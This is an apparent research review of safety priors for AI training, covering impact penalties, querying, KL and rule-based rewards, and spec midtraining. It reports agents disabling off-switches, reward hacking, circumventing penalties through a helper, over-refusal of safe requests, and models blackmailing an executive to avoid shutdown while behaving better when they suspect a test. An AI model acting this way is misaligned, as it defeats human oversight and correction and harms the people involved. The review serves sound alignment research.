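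Bounds that include a prior do better because they depend on how simple the trained network is, rather than on how many networks were possible. Wilson describes calculating one by training the network, measuring its error on the training data, compressing the network, and using the size of the compressed file in place of log₂(1/P). Researchers have recently made such bounds much tighter. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds for language models trained on the same 2 billion tokens, or pieces of text, that improve as the models get larger, as their actual performance does. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* instead uses the number of internal features that a model activates. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it guarantees an error of at most 14.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, so the guarantees are still much weaker than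 the models' actual performance.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the same reasoning to choosing a prompt for a language model, and finds that a more informative prior can tighten the bound when examples are scarce. But none of these results gives the number of comparisons that an impact penalty would save. To calculate it, developers would need to know how much probability the network's own prior gives to "don't break things" before any human feedback. A pretrained language model's training data includes a lot of text about vases and their owners, so its prior may already be good, in which case a hand-designed one would add little. Wilson points out that the bound holds for any prior, including one that the network doesn't use, so calculating a bound doesn't reveal the network's actual prior.

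The bounds also describe average error on cases from the same source as the training data, so they don't rule out reward hacking. A reward model could misjudge only 5% of ordinary plans, but if it gives some of the misjudged plans its highest scores, a well-trained agent may choose one of them almost every time.

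## What happened when side-effect penalties were combined with human input?

Since 2018, several research groups have combined a cautious default with some form of human input, and their agents avoided a good deal of simulated damage. But most of the experiments tested which questions to ask people, or whether a penalty works better than learning. Krakovna proposed measuring how many human comparisons an impact penalty saves by running the same learner with and without the penalty and counting the human answers, but few experiments have done this.

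### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. At every step, the penalty compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state b and averages the losses over all possible states y:

penalty = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

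In the gridworld where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, suppose the robot and the box can stand in 40 different arrangements, all reachable if the robot waits. Pushing the box into the corner makes 30 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75, while pushing it to the right makes only 4 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1. With the weight β at 10, the robot loses 7.5 points for the push into the corner and 1 point for the push to the right, so avoiding the corner is worth two extra steps.

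A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, fails this test. The robot can push the box back from the right, but then it ends up on the wrong side of the box, so both pushes get the maximum penalty. The penalty would also be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline involves an assumption about people. The table takes the failures from Krakovna and colleagues and the assumptions from a 2019 paper about a related penalty.

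| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room when the agent started | People had already arranged the room as they want it | Blocks other people's changes |
| Inaction | The room as it would be if the agent had never acted | Events already under way lead somewhere good | Undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The room as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | People and events keep adjusting to what the agent does | Ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

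Krakovna and colleagues built small test environments to show the first two failures. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten. In another, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

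The stepwise baseline avoids both failures by penalizing each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch actions that cause harm later, such as putting a vase on the belt, the program also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. Relative reachability with this baseline performed almost perfectly in all three worlds.

Nobody gave the agents feedback in these tests, but human judgement still affected the choice of β. For each world, the researchers tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, which the designers of a household robot wouldn't have. Krakovna and colleagues expected that combining a penalty with human oversight would reduce the input people have to give. They also suggested learning from feedback how much the reachability of each state matters, but they tested neither idea.

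### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's total reward are

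penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, on which the agent could expect 10, 6 and 4 points if it waited. After pushing the box into the corner, it could expect 10, 1 and 3. The changes add up to 6, and dividing by the original total of 20 gives 0.3. Multiplying by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the paper, gives a penalty of 0.2 for the push, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

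The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They attribute this to the fact that abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases. The method therefore assumes that whatever people want depends on the same things as many other goals. They also suggest reading λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be, which makes it an explicit safety prior.

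They compared methods in five gridworlds, using the stepwise baseline for their own method, attainable utility preservation. It got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability with the inaction baseline in three, and ordinary reinforcement learning in two. They expected relative reachability to do as well as their method if it used the same baseline and also counted gains in ability. The agent that succeeded in all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the test with an off-switch. As with relative reachability, no person answered any questions.

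### Known failures of impact penalties

The off-switch test shows why Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in what an agent can do. An agent that is about to be switched off can do more if it disables the switch, so a penalty on losses alone permits this, and the agents with that penalty did disable the switch. Penalising gains removes this loophole but, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, can also discourage the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

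Excess caution is harder to avoid because it depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal drop to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finishes if λ is above 1.

More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted the weight λ while the system runs. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but doesn't rule out an early accident. Such methods usually raise the weight after a bad outcome and lower it slightly after a good one. If the target is one bad outcome in a hundred, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease, so the weight settles only when bad outcomes are about that rare. The method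 therefore needs feedback, from a person or another source, on which outcomes were bad.

A penalty can also be too lax. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A penalty that uses this crash as its baseline would not penalize spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline than doing nothing, but designers would have to choose such a baseline for each task.

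An agent may also avoid the penalty by acting through a second agent, because both formulas measure only what the first agent can do. Suppose the robot builds a much more capable helper, which then restricts the robot so that it can do exactly as much as if it had stood still. The robot's penalty stays near zero however much the helper changes the world. Simulating the future reveals a helper whose work alters the robot's abilities, but not one that also offsets the alteration. Designers could measure people's abilities instead, but they would then have to describe what people can do and might want. The penalty was appealing partly because it didn't require such a description.

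Finally, neither formula distinguishes changes people want from changes they don't, except through the size of the task reward. Human input could help most here.

### Asking before changing anything

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) builds the ask-first rule from the house example into a planning program. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked.

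To decide what to ask, the program first plans as if it could change anything. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and its quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The program locks the carpet and plans again, and the new route moves a box and opens a door. It keeps locking whatever its plans would change until no new features turn up. In this example, four features are worth asking about: the carpet, two boxes and a door. A third box and another door don't matter, whatever the person answers.

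The agent may ask one question covering k features. For each possible question, it calculates how much better its plan could have been, at most, if it had asked a different one. It then picks the question for which this worst-case loss is smallest. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It matched an exhaustive search with less computation, and its advantage over simpler ways of choosing questions grew when there were many more relevant carpets than the agent could ask about.

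Every method that Zhang and colleagues tested kept the locked default, including the one that asked no questions. They therefore measured how good the questions were, but not how many answers the default saves people from giving. A robot without the default would cross the carpet without asking, so a fair comparison would have to count damage as well as questions.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers counted the questions a robot asks when it starts without a route it knows is permitted and must find one or prove that none exists. Suppose there are two routes. Both cross carpet 1, but one also crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. The chance that the owner permits crossing is 0.5 for carpet 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. Asking about carpet 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes.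 Starting with carpet 2, which the owner is more likely to permit, takes 2.24.

In larger simulations, their method needed close to the fewest possible questions. All the rival methods again used the same default. When every route needs something the owner has forbidden, the robot stops. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that this doesn't suit jobs in which some harm is unavoidable and the agent should keep it small.

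### Preferences in the state of a room

People also give information without answering questions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a room someone has lived in already reflects what that person wants. If Alice has been walking around for some time and a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, she has probably been avoiding it.

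Their program considers many possible reward functions for Alice. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that would have led to the room as the robot finds it. It then searches for the reward function that makes this room most likely, taking into account a mild prior over the weights, and adds the result to the robot's task reward. Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability in a set of small worlds:

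| Test | Task reward only | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Fragile toy train in the robot's path | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, with no task reward | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Toy train that needs a new battery, which the task reward omits | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase that Alice never had a reason to pass | Fails | Passes | Fails |

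In the battery test, one of Alice's two batteries is used up and the train is still running, so the robot infers that she wants it to run. The reachability penalty treats the used battery as damage. The penalty does better in the last test. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so the robot learns nothing about her wishes from finding it intact, and walks through it. When the robot doesn't know where Alice started, it considers more possible pasts and avoids the vase.

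Each method passes tests that the other fails, which is a good argument for combining them, but Shah and colleagues didn't run an agent that used both. The robot never asked Alice anything. The program also relied on hand-written features and exact knowledge of how the world works. It misses preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as the wish for oxygen in the atmosphere. Krakovna and colleagues expected it to also interfere with other people's changes, because it treats the starting state as the standard.

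*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later described the state of a room and explicit rewards or punishments as different kinds of human choice within one mathematical framework, so a learner could in principle use them together. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated walking and hopping robots and learned the features from data.

### Learning what to avoid from several kinds of feedback

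Saisubramanian and colleagues dropped the built-in penalty and learned one from feedback. Their agent starts with no knowledge of side effects. It puts its task first but accepts a limited loss of task reward, called the slack, to do less harm. With a slack of 2 points, the household robot could take the 38-point route round the vase instead of the 40-point route through it. The owner has to decide how much task reward the robot may give up, but not how many points a vase is worth.

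In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose which situations to ask about and which feedback format to use. The formats include approval of an action, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. After each round, the robot asks more about the kinds of situations where its predictions were most wrong. It picks a format based on how much that format has taught it, how much effort it takes the person, and how likely the person is to answer.

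They tested this in four simulated worlds, using artificial answers in three and recordings of people playing an Atari game in the fourth. The robot caused no more harm than the rival methods. In a navigation task where it had to damage some grass, its average travel cost was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the grass and 51 for one that knew the true penalties. When the robot used only one feedback format, it needed less feedback to learn to avoid harm from corrections than from approvals. A later version by Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) added a study with people and a physical robot, and reported that choosing the format this way speeds up learning.

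Anand and Saisubramanian's robot starts by labelling all its actions harmless, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. Anand and Saisubramanian compared their method with other ways of choosing questions, but not with a robot that starts by labelling all its actions harmful. That version would be easy to program, and testing it would show directly whether a cautious start reduces the number of answers the robot needs from people.

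Caution can also come from the way people label examples. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask an evaluator to mark a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The program gives that label to every moment in the stretch, so with enough data it may classify a safe moment as unsafe, but not the reverse. It also requests labels only for behaviour that includes enough unfamiliar states, so the requests become rarer as training goes on.

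*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a comparison with and without a cautious default. The agent watches people who have different goals but obey the same safety rules, such as drivers who turn left or right but all keep their distance. It summarises each demonstration as a set of feature averages, and may only behave in ways whose averages are a weighted mixture of those it has seen. If the safety rules set limits on weighted sums of the features, every such mixture is safe. More demonstrations widen the range of behaviour the agent is allowed.

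In gridworlds and a driving simulation, this agent learned to behave safely, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often learned unsafe policies. That supports building in the default, but the comparison doesn't isolate the default's effect. Lindner and colleagues' method also keeps the safety rules separate from the demonstrators' goals, which alone could account for some of the difference.

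### Staying close to a reference model

Most training of language models from human feedback already includes a hand-designed penalty of the same family. Developers keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and subtract points when the new model's behaviour departs from it:

total = reward model's score − β × ln(p(reply) / p_ref(reply))

Here p and p_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to the reply. The average of the logarithm over the new model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The baseline is what the reference model would have done. The method assumes that a model trained on people's writing and demonstrations already behaves tolerably.

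This penalty acts as a prior in a precise sense. The policy with the highest average total gives each reply a probability proportional to

p_ref(reply) × e^(score / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward model's score as the evidence. Suppose the reference model gives an honest reply 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. The trained model then flatters 23% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1. A reply that has zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the trained model, whatever its score.

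Unlike relative reachability, which measures changes in the world, the KL penalty measures changes in the agent's choices. Suppose a robot chooses at the first step of each 1,000-step trip whether to go down to the cellar, then stays where it is for the other 999 steps. A reference robot chooses the cellar on 1% of its trips, and a newly trained one on 50%. Their choices differ only at the first step, where the KL divergence is 1.6. That averages 0.0016 per step, although the new robot spends half its time in a place the reference robot hardly ever visits.

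Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They use the chi-squared divergence, which takes the ratio of the new frequency to the old, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages it over the reference policy's behaviour. For the two robots it is about 24. They prove that

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

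where r is the correlation between the learned reward and the true one on the reference policy's behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations of reward on that behaviour. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a measured gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. When χ² is 24, the measured gain has to reach about 3 before the formula guarantees any improvement at all.

Their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including training a language model from human feedback. This is good evidence that the choice of distance measure matters, and that a hand-designed penalty can make an imperfect learned reward more useful. The experiments don't show how much human feedback a better penalty would replace.

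## Do written principles reduce the training data that language models need?

The KL penalty holds a language model close to its reference model, which helps only if the reference model already behaves well. Developers can try to improve the reference model by writing a description of how it should behave, called a model spec or constitution, and training it on that document or on material derived from it. Like an impact penalty, the document can favour some interpretations of the training examples over others. Several studies report that this approach cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of ten or more, but language models wrote most of those examples, so it doesn't mainly reduce human work.

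### Rules that score replies

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a language model judges replies by written principles, such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and developers combine its judgements with human data. Mu and colleagues thought such principles left the model too much discretion about what counts as harmful, so they wrote more specific rules.

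They split a safety policy into statements that are easy to check, such as "the reply contains a short apology". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply. The total reward is

total = reward model's score + Σ wᵢ × P(statement i is true)

where the reward model comes from people's judgements of helpfulness alone. Suppose someone asks for malicious code, and the reward model gives 3 points to a reply containing the code and 1 point to a polite refusal. If the grader is 90% sure that the code is forbidden content, and forbidden content has a weight of −5, the scores become −1.5 and 1. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable, and fitted the weights so that better replies would outscore worse ones by at least 1 point.

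This is close to Krakovna's proposal, because people design one part of the reward and the system learns the rest from feedback. Mu and colleagues also give the number of human labels. For the ordinary feedback method, annotators rated four replies to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, or roughly 27,000 replies. The rule-based method needed 518 labelled replies, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. That is about a fiftieth as many, although they had to check each of the 518 against a list of statements. Human evaluators then judged the largest models:

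| Training | Replies free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness feedback only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model with human safety feedback never produced unsafe content, so it scored lower only because it refused too many safe requests. Even the model without any safety data had a higher F1 score. But on unsafe prompts from real conversations, only 69% of replies from the model without safety data were safe, compared with 96% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the model with human safety feedback.

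The model trained on the original human data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in that data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by adding bad refusals from a list of about 50, and the table shows the repaired version.

On a smaller model, they also cut the human safety data to 518 replies. The F1 score was 81.5, compared with 85.7 for the full human data and 94.1 for the rules. This is nearly the comparison needed to test Krakovna's claim, in which the same number of labelled replies is used with and without a hand-designed term. It isn't exact, because different people labelled the two sets and the automatic scoring relied on the same statements as the rules. Adding the rules to the full human safety data gave 93.9, so the extra human data brought no measurable benefit beyond the rules.

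The saving is small as a share of all the human data. Safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, and the rule-based version still used all the human comparisons about helpfulness.

### A test in which an agent faces shutdown

Later studies of written principles mostly use a test called agentic misalignment, which Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and other researchers working with Anthropic published in 2025. In its best-known scenario, as described by the technology news site VentureBeat, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. The agent can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him.

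The researchers tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Telling a model not to endanger people or use their personal affairs as leverage lowered the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so a written rule in the prompt helped but was far from enough.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean a model is safe. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. Training could therefore lower the score just by making a model better at recognising tests.

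### Training on the principles before the examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that example conversations often fail to teach good behaviour because they leave the underlying principle unclear. Their method adds a training stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from ordinary text, and fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Developers write a spec, and a language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss what the spec requires and why. The developers then train their model on these documents.

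In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used example conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or nothing beyond cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations.

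The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. Here the documents worked as a prior, because they influenced how the models generalized from ambiguous examples.

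Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the same effect in six models. Documents that praise American culture might make a model more pro-American on their own, without changing what it learns from cheese. To separate these possibilities, they measured how strongly each model showed a value, T, with and without each ingredient. Their test asks whether

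[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

is greater than zero. Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 50% to 70% in models that get the cheese conversations, and from 50% to 60% in models that don't. The result is 0.1, so the documents did more in combination with the conversations than they did alone.

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America, at 0.16, but not for affordability. The results suggest that the effect is unreliable, but they don't refute the original experiment, because Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials.

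For the shutdown test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were short exchanges with a user, whereas in the test the agent reads emails and discovers on its own that it has a chance to misbehave.

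They compared their method with the first stage of deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. This baseline trains the model on replies that follow the spec and on the written reasoning that leads to them. The table gives average rates of misaligned behaviour in two open models, along with the rates Baines and colleagues found when they retested the released models.

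| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The large improvement on Qwen2.5 held up. On Qwen3, the examples with reasoning account for most of the improvement, and in the retest the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11%. The spec also addresses the same weakness that the test measures, so it is a kind of problem-specific solution, written in prose instead of code.

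Li and colleagues then varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 reached similar misalignment rates with about 40 times fewer conversations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and about 10 times fewer with it. These figures come from a single training run for each condition, while the main results average four. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still made a difference.

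The total amount of training text may not have fallen. If an example conversation averages 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The method is still useful when good examples are harder to produce than documents, or when developers can't produce examples of the situations that worry them.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one divided them into many detailed subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the rules alone.

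The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. Explaining why a rule exists leaves less room to misread it. Qwen2.5 failed this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

### Teaching reasons at Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic dealt with the same problem in its own models. They think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, so when it had to act as an agent, it relied on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably including science fiction.

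The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests, in which an AI turns down an unethical way of reaching its goal. They then tried a very different set of conversations, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

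| Added conversations | Approximate tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More conversations with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like conversations with a 28th of the text. This doesn't measure how much data a constitution saves, because the researchers had also used written principles to improve the test-like conversations, prompting the model to value honesty, established rules and human oversight. Claude wrote both sets, but they differ in subject and in how the researchers made them, as well as in size.

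The researchers' method for making the advice conversations offers a better comparison. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Some of that difference may come from having a second draft, but the result suggests that a constitution can make the same number of examples much more useful.

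They also tried training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which is closer to Li and colleagues' approach. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the reward model that Anthropic used for learning from human preferences to select test-like conversations. This worked even worse than just checking that the AI had declined to misbehave. They believe that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

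Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about its constitution, on carefully written replies to difficult questions, and in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. It has used these techniques for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at OpenAI have emphasised the reinforcement learning stage. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved behaviour beyond the subjects used in training. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes another approach, in which several AI agents generate preference data directly from a long specification.

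### When the documents fail to carry over

A safety prior should still work when some of the data is bad, and it should cover cases that nobody demonstrated. Baines and colleagues tested both properties in a fictional shipping office, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to the qualified crews with the least work that year, and another describes clerks who maximise profit.

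Researchers fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, then tested them on cases where the motives conflict. The model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. When they changed 164 examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive, those rates dropped to 13% and 46%. The charter model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in ordinary chat.

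These data should override a soft prior. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 are evidence about motive. If each were only twice as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by about 10⁴⁹.

A similar experiment on the shutdown test is more worrying, because there the remaining 98% of the examples did support the spec. Replacing 2% of the conversations with ones that went against it raised Qwen2.5's misalignment rate from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%, so they still prevented about half of the misalignment. Human feedback could easily contain this many errors. If people answer at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 5% of their comparisons will be wrong. But random errors partly cancel out, so they should do less damage than examples that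 all err in the same direction.

The documents also only partly made up for rules missing from the examples. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used, the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were even smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

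The effect of the documents also depends on the training that follows. In one Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. This is a problem for Krakovna's proposal because developers usually train on human feedback with reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas the shipping examples left the motive open.

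OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports another negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another on scenarios in which AIs behave badly. After reasoning training, neither copy differed significantly from an unmodified model on agentic tests. Both did at least as well as the unmodified model on chat tests, so exposure to text about AI safety may have mattered more than whether the fictional AIs behaved well. The researchers had deliberately left out safety training, and their scenarios didn't teach a spec. The result therefore agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that documents work much better when combined with examples of good behaviour.

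Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported more success with Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Example conversations improved the results on every alignment test, and documents improved the results on most of them. The team achieved this only after many weeks without a positive result. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably act on them. The example conversations could also teach too much caution. When the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, it started doing so even for "What is 1+1?"

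### Whose data do written principles save?

Krakovna's proposal was about human data, but language models wrote the conversations that Li and colleagues saved and the 82 million tokens that Kutasov and colleagues saved. Their results are therefore mainly evidence of savings in computation and model-written text. At Lambert's prices of about a dollar for a human comparison and less than a cent for an AI one, reducing 80,000 model-written examples to 2,000 saves less than $780, if an example costs about as much as a comparison. The same reduction in human comparisons would save about $78,000. A learner that needs fewer examples from a model may also need fewer from people, but human answers are less consistent, and the experiments with contradictory examples suggest that this inconsistency could matter a great deal.

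The spec is also a form of human data, since people have to write it. A page of instructions can convey far more than a comparison, particularly to a model that already understands the language. Part of the saving may therefore come from letting people explain what they want instead of conveying it through thousands of choices. This is useful to a developer, but it differs from the mechanism Krakovna had in mind, in which a technical solution to a safety problem gives the learner a head start.

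A principle taught through documents is also a softer prior than a coded penalty. An impact penalty stays in the reward throughout training, whereas documents change the model's tendencies once, and later training can change them again. Rule-based rewards are in between, because the rules are written in ordinary language but breaking them lowers the reward throughout reinforcement learning. These rewards still depend on the grader's accuracy, which was about 94% with Mu and colleagues' largest model and only 44% with their smallest.

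The advantage of a spec is that it can cover side effects, shutdown and honesty in one document. A language model can interpret it using what it already knows about vases and their owners, so developers don't have to choose a baseline or list the features of a house. But this breadth makes it hard to attribute a reduction in training data to any one solution. Developers also lose some of the certainty about what they have built in, which Krakovna and Leike counted among the best reasons for using problem-specific solutions.

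The evidence supports only part of Krakovna's claim. Safety knowledge that people supply in advance can reduce the number of examples a model needs, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, provided that later training reinforces it. For human examples in particular, the best evidence comes from an experiment on chat refusals in which Mu and colleagues matched the number of labelled replies. None of these studies added a coded impact penalty to a language model and counted how many human judgements it saved.

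## Do models learn to avoid harm without a built-in solution?

Ordinary training might already teach models to leave things alone, in which case a coded impact penalty would save few human judgements. The two arguments for pure learning that Krakovna and Leike rated highest are that broad training on what people write and choose could teach a model ideas such as "don't break things" without extra work, and that feedback could cover dangers no designer had listed. In recent tests, models often recognised a harmful side effect when asked about it, but many caused it anyway, especially when nobody had mentioned the danger.

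### Safety rules that people share

People who want different things from a robot may still agree about what it shouldn't do. One owner wants a cup fetched and another wants the shoes put away, but both prefer trips where the robot doesn't break the vase. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) tested whether a system can learn the shared rule from such choices without labels saying which ones concern safety.

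They assume that each person's reward for a step is

reward = what this person wants + shared safety term

where the safety term is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Suppose trips last 12 steps and personal wishes are worth between −1 and 1 point per step. Two trips can then differ by at most 24 points on personal wishes. If K is above 24, everyone prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will rank the trips the same way.

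However, that reward model also learns personal preferences, particularly those of the people who answered most often. If most answers came from people who like a slow robot, the learned reward would slow the robot down on jobs that need speed. Lin and Brown therefore combine policies instead of rewards. Their program infers from each person's answers what kind of behaviour that person wants, and learns a policy for each kind. For a new task, a controller picks among these policies at every step to maximise only the task reward. Since each policy avoids what everyone objected to, the combination should avoid it too.

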